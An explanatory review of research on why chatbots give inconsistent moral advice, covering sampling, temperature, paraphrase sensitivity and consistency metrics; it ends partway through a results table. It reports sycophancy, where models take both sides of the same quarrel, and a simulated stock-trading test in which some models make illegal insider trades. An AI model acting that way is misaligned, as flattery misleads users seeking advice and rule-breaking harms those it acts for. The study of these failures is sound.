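# Inconsistent moral advice from language models and its effect on users

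## What it means for a chatbot's moral advice to vary

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do not always give the same answer to the same moral question. On 14 December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023). It argued for the sacrifice in some answers and against it in others. Models have improved a lot since then, but their moral advice still varies, for several reasons.

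Many people now ask for such advice. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an April survey of 1,082 US adult citizens, 25% said they had used AI to get advice on a personal matter, the same share as had used it for recipes and cooking. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) suggests a lower figure for recent use. It found that 27% of US adults online had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of several social and personal purposes, including entertainment. Of that group, 38% had asked for advice on things like relationships or life choices, which comes to about one adult in ten. Neither figure separates moral questions from the rest, and doing so would be hard, since a question like "should I lend my brother money again?" is partly about money and partly about what one brother owes another.

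### How one question gets two answers

Given all the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Software then picks one token at random, favoring the more probable ones, and adds it to the text. The process repeats until the answer ends. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they produce that text in the same way.

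Suppose Maya has promised to look after her sister's children on Saturday, but on Thursday a friend offers her a ticket to see her favourite band that day, and she cancels on her sister. She asks a chatbot whether she was wrong. The answer begins "Cancelling was", and the model gives "understandable" a 70% probability of coming next and "unfair" a 30% probability, then picks between them at random using those probabilities. Each later word depends on the earlier ones, so the rest of the answer supports whichever judgment was picked. After "understandable", the words that fit best are about the two days' notice and how rarely the band tours, while after "unfair" they are about promises and a sister with no babysitter. Real answers involve hundreds of these random picks, and the decisive one may come later or be harder to spot.

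Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, tested whether a single word can change a model's final answer. They had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, write an answer. At each position in the text, they swapped in other words that the model had rated as likely and let it finish the text many times. At some positions the swap led to a different final answer. Some of these "forking tokens" were just punctuation marks. In their simplest illustration, a question about the British head of state, a model that writes "the current year is 2021" on the way to its answer ends with Queen Elizabeth, and one that writes "2024" ends with King Charles. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) has newer examples from a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on school arithmetic. It traces one wrong total to a comma. When the model put a comma after "There are 4 friends",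 it went on to leave the birthday host out of the count, but when it put the word "invited" there instead, it counted correctly.

In a moral dilemma, both possible answers may be reasonable, so the text may not show that the model could have answered differently. In arithmetic, one of the two answers is a mistake that a careful reader can catch. The tone of a moral answer doesn't help either. Bigelow and colleagues point out that the last few words of an answer follow almost with certainty from the text before them. By the time Maya's answer reaches its closing sentence, the model may give the word "wrong" a probability close to 100%, even though the answer could easily have gone the other way at the start.

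A setting called temperature controls how much randomness enters the choice of each next word. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the model's probabilities as they stand. Lower temperatures favour the likelier words more strongly, and higher ones favour them less. If two words have probabilities of 70% and 30%, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to about 84% and 16%, and a temperature of 2 changes them to about 60% and 40%. At 0, the software always takes the likeliest word, so in principle the same prompt produces the same text every time. This does not improve the model's judgment. The considerations that gave "unfair" its 30% are still there, but the user never sees the answer they would have produced.

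Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, placed models in simulated jobs that involved a moral conflict and found that changing the temperature setting alone could shift the rate of violations by up to 48 percentage points. People who use a chat app normally cannot choose the temperature. Developers who build on the models often can, but according to the release notes in Anthropic's *Claude Platform* (2026), trying to change it on Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8 produces an error.

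### What the user sees

A few terms make the rest easier to discuss. A *verdict* is the bottom-line moral judgment in an answer, such as "wrong" or "not wrong". A *run* is one fresh answer from a model in a new conversation. The *verdict distribution* is the share of runs in which a model reaches each possible verdict on one prompt. Suppose that for Maya's question it is 70% "not wrong" and 30% "wrong". (Models can also decline to take a side, in which case the distribution has a third entry.)

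Maya asks the chatbot once, gets a fluent answer explaining that people may change their plans if they give fair notice, and goes to the concert. If a thousand people typed her exact words, about 300 would get equally fluent advice to ring their sister and apologise instead. Nothing on Maya's screen shows this. A human friend who was 70% sure would probably let her hear some doubt, but a single answer from the chatbot gives her almost no information about how often it would give the same advice.

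Maya could ask again, but two runs from a 70/30 distribution agree 58% of the time, and she might reasonably take a repeated verdict as confirmation. With five runs, she would have an 83% chance of seeing both verdicts. More lopsided distributions are harder to detect. At 95/5, five runs produce both verdicts only about 23% of the time. With an even split, which Libert and colleagues describe as "opposite treatments across indistinguishable runs", both verdicts are equally likely, and either would come with an argument.

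### Four kinds of variation

All the variation in Maya's case so far is *resampling variance*, which is variation in the verdict across runs of exactly the same prompt. A user can detect it by pasting the same words into several new conversations. The conversations have to be new, with any memory of earlier chats switched off, because otherwise the model computes the second answer from text that includes the first.

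Maya might also have described the same events in other words. *Wording sensitivity* is a change in the verdict distribution when someone rephrases a prompt without altering the morally relevant facts. If "I cancelled on my sister" gives a 70/30 split between verdicts and "I told my sister I couldn't babysit after all" gives 40/60, the phrasing is affecting the verdict when it shouldn't. Libert and colleagues wrote five paraphrases of each of their scenarios and tested them on nine leading models. In the most extreme case, changing the paraphrase moved the rate of one verdict by 99 percentage points.

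A user who rephrases a question and gets a new verdict has found an inconsistency, but cannot tell whether it came from the wording or from chance. If a model gives one verdict 70% of the time and the other 30%, two answers will differ 42% of the time even if the wording has no effect. Showing that the wording caused the change requires running each version many times. Researchers do this, unlike ordinary users. The 2022 finding has the same ambiguity. Krügel and colleagues started a new conversation for each question but also varied the phrasing, so their contradictory answers could have come from the phrasing, from chance or from both.

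The advice can also depend on who is asking. Suppose Maya's sister describes the quarrel to the same chatbot from her side. If it tells Maya that she was free to cancel and tells her sister that Maya let her down, it has taken both sides. The usual cause is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to affirm the person it is talking to. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports that a model sided with the narrator from both perspectives in about 45% of the cases in one benchmark. Outright flattery seems to be rarer in real use. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, roughly 6% of the sample. An automated classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships, a category that would include most quarrels like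 Maya's. The rate was also higher when users pushed back (18%) than when they did not (9%). These rates are not comparable with the 45% because the classifier saw only one side of each story and could not check what the chatbot would have told the other party.

A model can give the same answer every time it gets the same prompt and still adapt its advice to the user. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. When the researchers put the decision directly to ChatGPT-5.5, it gave the charity the full £97 in all 20 queries. When participants discussed the decision with it in a live chat, it suggested about £37 on average. Maier and colleagues think it was accommodating the user's perspective. That seems likely, although a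 live chat also differs from a direct query in length and wording, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the user.

Users can't easily recognize sycophancy as an inconsistency, because the contradictory answer appears in someone else's conversation. Maya could test for it by retelling the story from her sister's point of view, but people in the middle of a quarrel are not often inclined to do this. They may still notice the agreeableness. In the Elon University survey, 35% of those who used AI for social or personal purposes said it sometimes agreed with them too much.

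Finally, different models give different advice. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave the same everyday conflicts to four models from four companies. Two models agreed on the verdict in 63% to 77% of cases, depending on the pair. This is the easiest kind of variation for users to detect, because they can put the same question to two chatbots. In the Elon University survey, 47% of people already used more than one regularly. It is also the least surprising kind, since people don't expect two advisers to agree on everything.

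A chatbot's advice can also change when a company updates the model, even if the product keeps its name. Anthropic found half as much sycophancy in relationship guidance from Claude Opus 4.7 as from Opus 4.6, the version before it. That is an improvement, but someone who described the same problem in the same words after the update might get different advice. Companies withdraw old versions, which often makes it impossible to check whether the advice has changed. Anthropic retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the four models Van Nuenen and Sachdeva studied, in February 2026, the month before their study came out. Researchers can apply for continued access, but ordinary users have only the old conversations they saved.

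### The test cases

Most of the research uses one of two kinds of moral problem. The older kind is the trolley problem, which philosophers have argued over since the 1960s. In the *switch dilemma*, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In the *bridge dilemma*, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. Utilitarians, who judge actions by their consequences, tend to accept the sacrifice in both cases. Followers of Kant object to the push because it uses a person as a mere means. Most people favour hitting the switch and disapprove of pushing the stranger.

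These majorities make the pair useful in experiments on advice, because a researcher can see whether an answer moves people towards the prevailing view or away from it. The pair's fame is a weakness, however. Krügel and colleagues noted that developers could easily train a chatbot to recognise the trolley problem and respond to it with care, which would not change how it handles less recognisable dilemmas.

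The other kind comes from "Am I the Asshole", a forum on the website Reddit where people describe a conflict from their own lives and ask strangers to judge them. In one post that Van Nuenen and Sachdeva discuss, the narrator's girlfriend, who often suffers from anxiety after caffeine, asked for a cup of Earl Grey. The narrator asked if she was sure, and she felt judged. Three of their four models found no one at fault, and the remaining one blamed the girlfriend. Commenters on the forum give their verdicts with five standard labels:

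| Label | Meaning on the forum | Who is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| YTA | "You're the Asshole" | The narrator |
| NTA | "Not the Asshole" | The other party |
| ESH | "Everyone Sucks Here" | Everyone involved |
| NAH | "No Assholes Here" | No one |
| INFO | "More information needed" | No verdict yet |

The posts are numerous and much closer than trolley problems to what people ask chatbots. The forum also tags every thread with one of the five labels, which provides a human answer for comparison, though an imperfect one. Commenters hear only the narrator's side, and Maier and colleagues point out that the norm on Reddit is to be argumentative, so a chatbot that seems lenient compared with the forum might not seem lenient compared with an ordinary friend. Models' training data may also include old posts and their verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used posts from January to March 2025 to reduce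 that risk.

Researchers also differ in how many labels they use. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva keep all five, while *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026), a study of whether verdicts change with the genders of the people in a post, combines them into two. The choice affects how inconsistent a model appears. A move from "Not the Asshole" to "No Assholes Here" counts as a changed verdict on the five-label scale, but it would not on a scale that records only whether the narrator is at fault, because both labels clear the narrator.

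## How inconsistency is measured

The number of labels, the formula, and whether the wording stays the same between two answers all affect how inconsistent a model looks. An invented example makes the measures easier to compare.

Suppose a shopper gets home, finds that the cashier gave her £20 too much change, and asks a chatbot whether she should return it. A researcher writes five paraphrases of her question, all with the same facts, and runs each one 100 times. The model answers "yes" at a rate of 0.9 on four of the paraphrases and 0.1 on the fifth, for an average of 0.74.

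### Counting disagreements

If p is the rate of "yes" answers, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). This is 18% whether p is 0.9 or 0.1, so for any of the five paraphrases, someone who pastes the same words into two new conversations has an 18% chance of getting opposite verdicts. If each run uses a paraphrase picked at random, p becomes the average rate of 0.74, and the chance of disagreement rises to about 38%. This second figure is closer to the chance that two shoppers would get opposite verdicts if they described the same situation in their own words.

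Three-run agreement is the chance that three runs all give the same verdict. With two possible verdicts, it is p³ + (1 − p)³, where p is the chance that a run gives a particular one of them. It is 73% for each of the paraphrases. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran each of their Reddit posts three times and found identical verdicts on 96.1% of posts for GPT-4.1 and 86.6% for DeepSeek V3. This measure is easy to understand, but it falls as the number of runs increases. When p is 0.9, two runs agree 82% of the time and five runs agree 59% of the time, so studies that use different numbers of runs are not directly comparable.

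A *flip rate* is the share of cases in which the verdict differs from a reference verdict on the same dilemma. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used the most common verdict from three runs of the original post as the reference and compared it with one run of each rewritten version. If the shopper's first paraphrase is the original, the fifth flips the reference verdict 88% of the time and the other three flip it 12% of the time, for an average of 31%. If the fifth paraphrase is the original, every other version flips the verdict 88% of the time. The flip rate therefore depends partly on which wording the researcher starts from, even when the model is the same.

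With five labels, three runs can also produce three different verdicts, leaving no majority and no obvious reference verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva dropped 40 posts for this reason, but these are probably some of the least stable cases.

The 12% comes entirely from chance, since those paraphrases have the same "yes" rate as the original. Researchers therefore compare flip rates with a *noise floor*, the rate at which a model's answers differ when the prompt is unchanged. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's noise floor is the share of posts on which three runs were not unanimous, which was between 4% and 13% depending on the model. In the shopper's case it would be 27%, more than twice the 12% that chance adds to the flip rate, because three runs are more likely to differ from one another than a single run is to differ from their majority. This floor is therefore too high for the comparison, and a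 flip rate below it could still include a real effect of wording.

### Entropy and kappa

When there are more than two verdicts, a single rate no longer describes the whole distribution. *Normalized entropy* does, on a scale from 0 (always the same verdict) to 1 (all verdicts equally common):

NE = −(1 / log K) × Σ pₖ log pₖ

Here K is the number of possible verdicts and pₖ is the share of runs that reach verdict k. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva estimated pₖ from 15 runs on each of 200 posts.

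For one of the shopper's paraphrases, the 90/10 split gives a normalized entropy of 0.47 if "yes" and "no" are the only options. If the model had five labels available and used only two, the same split would score 0.20, and even a 50/50 split would score only 0.43. The formula also does not account for what the labels mean. An even split between "Not the Asshole" and "No Assholes Here", which both clear the narrator, has the same entropy as an even split between "Not the Asshole" and "You're the Asshole".

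*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of healthcare decisions, uses a simpler measure, the share of ten runs that give the most common answer. The median share was between 63% and 84% depending on the question, which the study compares with a chance level of 20% for questions with five options. That baseline is too low. If a model picked at random among five options, its most common answer would make up about 38% of ten runs on average, because some options would come up more often than others by chance. The medians were still well above 38%.

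*Cohen's kappa* adjusts agreement for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two sets of verdicts would match by chance, given each set's overall mix of labels. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa is only useful across many dilemmas. If a model answers "yes" to a single prompt 90% of the time, two runs agree 82% of the time, but chance would also produce 82% agreement, so kappa is 0.

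Kappa can also be misleading when nearly all the verdicts are the same. Two people checked 100 of Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's rewritten posts to see whether each rewrite had changed the intended feature. They agreed on 98%, yet kappa was 0.00 because one person had answered "yes" every time. A model that clears almost every narrator could get a low kappa for the same reason, even if its verdicts rarely change.

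### Stability, monotonicity, decisiveness and Pareto viability

Libert and colleagues proposed four scores that measure different kinds of failure. In their simulated jobs, "yes" means that the model took a certain action. They combined five paraphrases of each scenario with five levels of escalation, raising one quantity and keeping everything else the same. For the shopper, the levels could be £1, £5, £20, £50 and £200 of extra change. They ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times.

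*Stability*, or S, measures how far the "yes" rate moves between paraphrases:

S = 1 − √(average over levels of [s² − p̄(1 − p̄)/n] / 0.30)

At each level, s² is the sample variance of the five rates, p̄ is their average and n is the number of runs per paraphrase. The term p̄(1 − p̄)/n is the variance that chance alone would produce, and if subtracting it gives a negative number, the result is set to zero. Without this correction, a model would look less stable just because the researcher ran it fewer times. The 0.30 is the largest possible s² for five paraphrases, which occurs when three always give one verdict and two always give the other. At the £20 level, s² is 0.128 and the chance term is about 0.002, so S is 1 − √(0.126/0.30), or about 0.35. S does not measure resampling variance, so it would be 1, its maximum, even if every paraphrase had a "yes" rate of 0.5.

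*Monotonicity*, or M, measures whether the verdict moves in one direction as the stakes rise. Suppose the average "yes" rates from £1 to £200 are 0.30, 0.50, 0.74, 0.64 and 0.94, so that the model is less keen on returning £50 than £20. The formula compares the net change N, from the first level to the last, with the total movement T, which counts every step up or down:

M = N / (T − e)

The correction e is the amount of back-and-forth expected from chance. Here N is 0.64, T is 0.84 and e is about 0.07, so M is 0.83. If the reversals are no bigger than chance would explain, M is set to 1. A model can therefore score 1 by ignoring the stakes. It can also score 1 by becoming steadily less willing to return the money as the sum grows, because M does not depend on the direction of the change. Libert and colleagues chose this to avoid building a moral view into the score.

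*Decisiveness*, or D, is lowest when the verdict is a coin flip:

D = 1 − 4 × average over levels of p̄(1 − p̄)

At £20, this gives 1 − 4 × 0.74 × 0.26, or about 0.23. The formula scores each level separately and then averages the scores, so a model that always says "no" at £1 and always "yes" at £200 still counts as decisive.

*Pareto viability*, or P, is the only one of the scores that needs a correct answer. Libert and colleagues added information that settled the dilemma, so that everyone affected preferred the same option and everyone in charge allowed it. For the shopper, the shop might ring to say that she should keep the money, which she would like to do anyway. If c is the share of runs in which the model picks the agreed option, then:

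P = 2c − 1

A model that picks it 95% of the time gets 0.90, and one that guesses gets 0. Negative values of P count as zero. The overall score is the geometric mean of S, M, D and P, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

### Separating chance from wording

D has a problem, which is that it uses rates averaged over paraphrases. The variance of a "yes" or "no" verdict is p̄(1 − p̄), and this has two parts:

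p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pₖ(1 − pₖ) + average of (pₖ − p̄)²

Here pₖ is the "yes" rate on paraphrase k. The average of pₖ(1 − pₖ) is the variance within wordings, which remains even when the prompt stays the same. The average of (pₖ − p̄)² is the variance between wordings. For the shopper, the total variance is 0.192, with 0.090 within wordings and 0.102 between them. Doubling the total gives the 38% disagreement rate for randomly chosen wordings, and doubling the part within wordings gives the 18% rate for a single wording.

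D depends only on the total, so very different models can get the same score:

| "Yes" rates on the five paraphrases | Variance within wordings | Variance between wordings | S | D | Chance that two runs of one prompt disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.102 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 18% |
| 0.74 on all five | 0.192 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 38% |
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0% |

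The model in the bottom row has the lowest D, but it always gives the same verdict when the same prompt is repeated. All of its inconsistency comes from changes in wording. A low D therefore does not prove that a model answers a given prompt at random.

Libert and colleagues draw that conclusion about a scenario in which a customer asks a financial service about its data policy. Six of the nine models had a D below 0.20, and they write that "the same prompt produces opposite verdicts roughly half the time". This might be true of some of the models, but it can't be inferred from D alone. S helps because it measures the variance between wordings. With five paraphrases, the variance within wordings is roughly (1 − D)/4 − 0.24 × (1 − S)². Llama 3.3 had a D of 0.15 and an S of 0.59 on this scenario, which gives a variance of 0.17. Two runs of the same prompt would then disagree about 34% of the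 time on average, which is a lot but well below half. A model that gave one verdict 78% of the time and the opposite verdict 22% of the time would have the same rate of disagreement.

A simple fix would be to calculate D for each paraphrase and then average the results, as Libert and colleagues already do with escalation levels. The shopper's model would then score 0.64 instead of 0.23, and S would still record the effect of the odd paraphrase.

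*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separated chance variation from the effect of question form. It asked moral questions in several forms and repeated them, using a method that engineers developed to check measuring instruments. Across 23 model configurations, chance differences between repeats made up a median of 9.8% of the variance across question forms, and the forms themselves made up the other 90.2%. Even at a temperature of 1, 40% of the repeated combinations of question and form produced the same answer every time. Running one form many more times would have done little to reveal the inconsistency between forms.

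*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that grade other models' answers. It divides the variance of the scores across reworded versions by their variance across exact repeats. A ratio above 1 means the presentation affects the grade. In the shopper's case, the equivalent ratio would be 0.192/0.090, or about 2.1.

### Measuring free text

These formulas need a clear verdict from each run, but chatbots usually answer in paragraphs. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, offered an early solution. Their survey, MoralChoice, gave 28 models short dilemmas with two possible actions. In one, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks for help to die, and the model can assist or refuse. They defined the *action likelihood* as the total probability of all the texts that express a preference for an action:

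P(action | question) = Σ P(text | question), summed over every text that chooses the action

Researchers estimated how likely a model was to choose each action by sampling five or ten answers to each version of a question and sorting them with matching rules. They used samples because there are far too many possible texts to list. Each dilemma had six versions, which combined three question styles with two orders for the actions. The average likelihood across the versions is the *marginal action likelihood*, which is 0.74 for the shopper's "yes". *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) still uses both measures.

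Scherrer and colleagues weighted each version equally, but they pointed out that analysts can choose other weights and that this choice can change the result. If half of all shoppers used the fifth paraphrase, the average "yes" rate would be 0.5, and two randomly chosen shoppers would get opposite verdicts 50% of the time instead of 38%.

They also had a way to separate uncertainty from sensitivity to wording. The average entropy within each version, which they called QF-E, shows how uncertain the model is when the wording stays fixed. Question-form consistency, or QF-C, shows how similar the versions are to one another:

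QF-C = 1 − average over versions of KL(distribution for that version ‖ average distribution)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is 0 when they are identical. Entropy can be split the same way as variance. The shopper's marginal entropy of 0.83 bits consists of 0.47 within wordings and 0.36 between them, so QF-E is 0.47 and QF-C is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. Scherrer and colleagues counted a model as certain if its QF-E was below 0.7 and consistent if its QF-C was above 0.6. Those thresholds seem generous, because a model that reversed its verdict on one paraphrase in five, on every dilemma, would count as both.

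Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024), in *SaGE*, tried to avoid fixed options altogether. They had one model paraphrase each moral question five times and collected answers from 11 others. They then had a model turn each answer into a "rule of thumb", a short principle such as "you should keep your promises". Another program converted the texts into lists of numbers called embeddings, which tend to be close together when texts have similar meanings. The final score, Semantic Graph Entropy, treats the texts as points in a network and measures how spread out they are. The clearest formula is in an early version of the work, *Measuring Moral Inconsistencies in Large Language Models* (2024):

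SGE = 1 − D(G) × (−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

D(G) is the average distance between pairs of texts and is unrelated to decisiveness. pᵢ is text i's share of all the distances. Identical answers have an average distance of 0 and score 1. (The later paper prints a different formula that is missing a minus sign and, as printed, would give five identical answers a score above 2.) Suppose the shopper's five paraphrases produce four identical "yes" answers and one "no" at a distance of 0.5 from each of them. The score is then about 0.72, using natural logarithms.

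Embeddings don't always reflect whether two answers agree, because answers can reach opposite verdicts in similar language, or the same verdict in very different language. Bonagiri and colleagues compared the scores with people's judgments of whether pairs of answers meant the same thing, and found a correlation of 0.56 for answers and 0.59 for rules of thumb. This was better than the older measures they tried, but it leaves most of the variation in human judgments unexplained. Both versions of the paper give scores of 0.641 and 0.681 for the two OpenAI models, but the early version reports that GPT-4 was more consistent and the later one reports that GPT-3.5 was.

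One of their experiments still helps separate the effects of chance and wording. When they asked the same question five times, consistency fell as they raised the temperature, but when they used five paraphrases of the question, temperature made almost no difference. This suggests that wording already accounted for most of the variation between answers to the paraphrases.

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, wrote three versions of each prompt and collected one answer to each from three fairly small open models. AI agents and human annotators then translated the answers into logical statements about what is obligatory, permissible, necessary or possible. The researchers compared each pair of answers for contradictions. This method can detect conflicts between two lines of reasoning even when both reach the same verdict, which a simple count of verdicts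 would miss.

It can also find contradictions that are hard to see in the original answers. One scenario concerns a woman with late-stage dementia who keeps asking for her dead husband, and whose child tells her that he is at the grocery store. One prompt stressed that lying breaks a duty to tell the truth, and another stressed that telling the truth puts a rule above protecting a vulnerable person. Both asked if this was morally correct. Llama hedged both times, answering first that the morality of the choice depends on motivations and consequences, and then that it depends on weighing honesty against harm. Nokhiz and colleagues counted this as a conflict, but both statements could easily be true. The prompts also invite judgments on opposite acts, lying and telling the truth, so even a consistent adviser could answer "yes" to one and "no" to the other.

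The study's headline contradiction rate of 78% comes from one scenario, in which seven of nine pairs were contradictory. Across all the scenarios, its tables show 19 contradictions in 108 pairs, or about 18%. Each prompt was run only once per model, so some of these contradictions could be due to chance rather than the wording.

### Too few runs and unreliable labels

If a model gives a verdict at a true rate p, the rate estimated from n runs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). When p is 0.9, this is 3 percentage points with 100 runs and 9.5 points with 10. Ten runs would miss the minority verdict about 35% of the time. Precision also depends on the number of dilemmas. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found that five leading models each gave both paraphrases the same verdict in at least 9 of 10 pairs, but with only 10 pairs the 95% confidence intervals extend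 about 20 points either way.

Repeated runs are still needed when the temperature is set to 0. Libert and colleagues repeated batches of 300 runs of one scenario and found that the results varied by 3 to 10 percentage points between batches. Lowering the temperature did not reduce this variation.

Pooling different questions can make a consistent model look inconsistent. In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2024) had models rate their agreement with utilitarian statements from 1 to 7. They discarded 5 of their 30 measurements because the variance of the ratings exceeded a cut-off they chose by looking at a chart. But each measurement combined ratings of four or five different statements. A model that strongly agreed with one statement and strongly disagreed with another would have had a high variance even if it gave each statement the same rating every time.

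Labelling is a problem for any study that turns free text into verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, as a judge to sort free-text answers into five categories, and had two people label a sample to check it. The two people chose the same category only 66% of the time (kappa 0.57), but they agreed 89% of the time (kappa 0.76) on whether an answer blamed the narrator. The judge's agreement with the two people was lower on the five categories, with kappas of 0.36 and 0.47, but was between 0.79 and 0.90 on whether an answer blamed the narrator.

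Labelling mistakes usually make a consistent model look less consistent. If a judge mislabels one "yes" or "no" answer in ten at random, a model that never changes its verdict will appear to change it in 18% of pairs of answers. The same error rate would raise the apparent disagreement for any one of the shopper's paraphrases from 18% to 30%. When verdicts come from free text, a change on the five-label scale is therefore weak evidence of inconsistency, much weaker than a change in whether the narrator is to blame.

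Hedged answers can hide inconsistency. GPT-4.1-mini chose "No Verdict" for 40% of the sample, while the two people chose it for 15% to 19%. If one answer gently criticises the narrator and another gently supports them, a judge that labels both "No Verdict" will record perfect agreement. A model that always replies "it depends" would have a normalized entropy of 0 and a three-run agreement of 100%. Similarly, when calculating D, Libert and colleagues count a model that always waits for human input as decisive, which is reasonable because waiting can be the right choice when a decision is uncertain. In MoralChoice, by contrast, Scherrer and colleagues recorded a likelihood of 0.5 when a model gave no usable answer to one version of a question, so a model that always refused would appear to be choosing at random.

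Consistency scores also don't measure whether the advice is good. *Consistency Is Not Validity* therefore tests separately whether a verdict changes when the options appear in reverse order, whether the model accepts a user's questionable premises, and whether it sides with the narrator. A chatbot that told every shopper to keep the money would pass the first test.

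## How often verdicts change when everyday conflicts are judged again

When a model gives two verdicts on the same question, the usual reason is randomness in how it chooses words. Setting the temperature to 0 removes that randomness, but in practice the answers still vary.

### Why answers vary even at temperature 0

Engineers at Thinking Machines, an AI company, gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0 (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). They got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the response gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City", and more differences followed.

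The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. For example, a computer may calculate (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. To save time, a server processes many users' requests together, and the software may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. The probability that a model gives each word therefore depends very slightly on how busy the server is. When Thinking Machines made the order the same for every batch size, all 1,000 answers matched. In a separate speed test, an early version of this fix took 42 seconds to do what normally took 26. The problem persists, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) warns that it can be large enough to invalidate test results that ignore it.

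Differences this small matter only when two words are almost equally likely. They wouldn't reverse a 70/30 choice like the one between "understandable" and "unfair" in Maya's answer. But a long answer contains hundreds of choices, some of them very close, and one changed word can lead to a different argument. Models that reason in hidden text may produce thousands of words before they reach a verdict, which gives two runs many more chances to diverge. One run's reasoning might begin with the sister who has no babysitter and another's with how rarely the band tours, and Maya would see only the final answers.

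Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, list other causes unrelated to how the software picks words. A chatbot may search the web and find different pages, or draw on its memory of earlier chats, so that the model gets a different prompt even when the user's question is the same. The company may also have updated the model without notice, so if Maya asks again a month later and gets a new verdict, she can't tell whether chance or a new model caused it. Some services let developers fix the "seed", a number that determines the random choices, but Hydari and Iqbal note that this usually doesn't remove differences caused by batching or model versions.

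### How temperature changes decisions

Libert and colleagues measured the effect of temperature with a published scenario in which a model works as a stock trader and can break the law by trading on inside information. They ran it 300 times at each of eleven temperatures from 0 to 1. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never made the illegal trade. Mistral Small 3.2 made it in 59% to 76% of runs, slightly less often as the temperature rose. Qwen3 235B went from 1.7% at a temperature of 0 to about 30% at 0.7 and above. DeepSeek V3.1 changed the most. Its rate rose from 5.3% at 0 to 53.3% at 0.6, then fell at higher temperatures.

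At a temperature of 0, a model picks the most likely word at each step, but this doesn't always lead to the most likely decision. Suppose a model starts its answer with one of three words. The most likely, at 40%, always leads to a refusal, and the other two, at 30% each, always lead to the trade. The model makes the trade in 60% of runs at a temperature of 1, but never at 0. Something like this could explain DeepSeek's numbers. A developer who tested DeepSeek only at 0 would have concluded that it almost never breaks the law.

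DeepSeek's choices varied even at a temperature of 0. It made the trade in about 16 of the 300 runs. Rounding is the likely cause, although Libert and colleagues did not test this.

The six repeated batches at a fixed temperature differed by 3 to 10 percentage points, but most of that is probably sampling error. Six batches of 300 will typically span about 7 points by chance if the true rate is 50%, and about 3 points if it is 5%. Surprisingly, the spread did not shrink at lower temperatures.

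The three models that always refused may have learned to recognise the scenario. Libert and colleagues raise this possibility, and it is one reason they wrote new scenarios for their main study.

### Running the same Reddit posts again

Most of the conflicts that people bring to chatbots are less clear-cut than a crime such as insider trading. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B on 2,939 posts from the forum "Am I the Asshole". They set the temperature to 0.4 and asked for one of the forum's five labels, followed by a one-paragraph explanation.

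After running each original post three times, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, write eleven altered versions of it. Three contained surface edits, such as an extra sentence about the weather. Six contained persuasion cues, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". The other two changed the narration. Two people checked 100 of these versions and agreed that every one kept the core conflict. On a smaller sample, the researchers also changed the elicitation format, which is how they asked for an answer.

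The noise floor here is the share of posts on which three runs of the original did not all give the same verdict. The other columns are flip rates.

| Model | Noise floor | Surface edits | Persuasion cues | Changed narration | Explanation before verdict | Instructions moved | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% | 13% | 11% | 53% |
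| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% | 30% | 21% | 69% |
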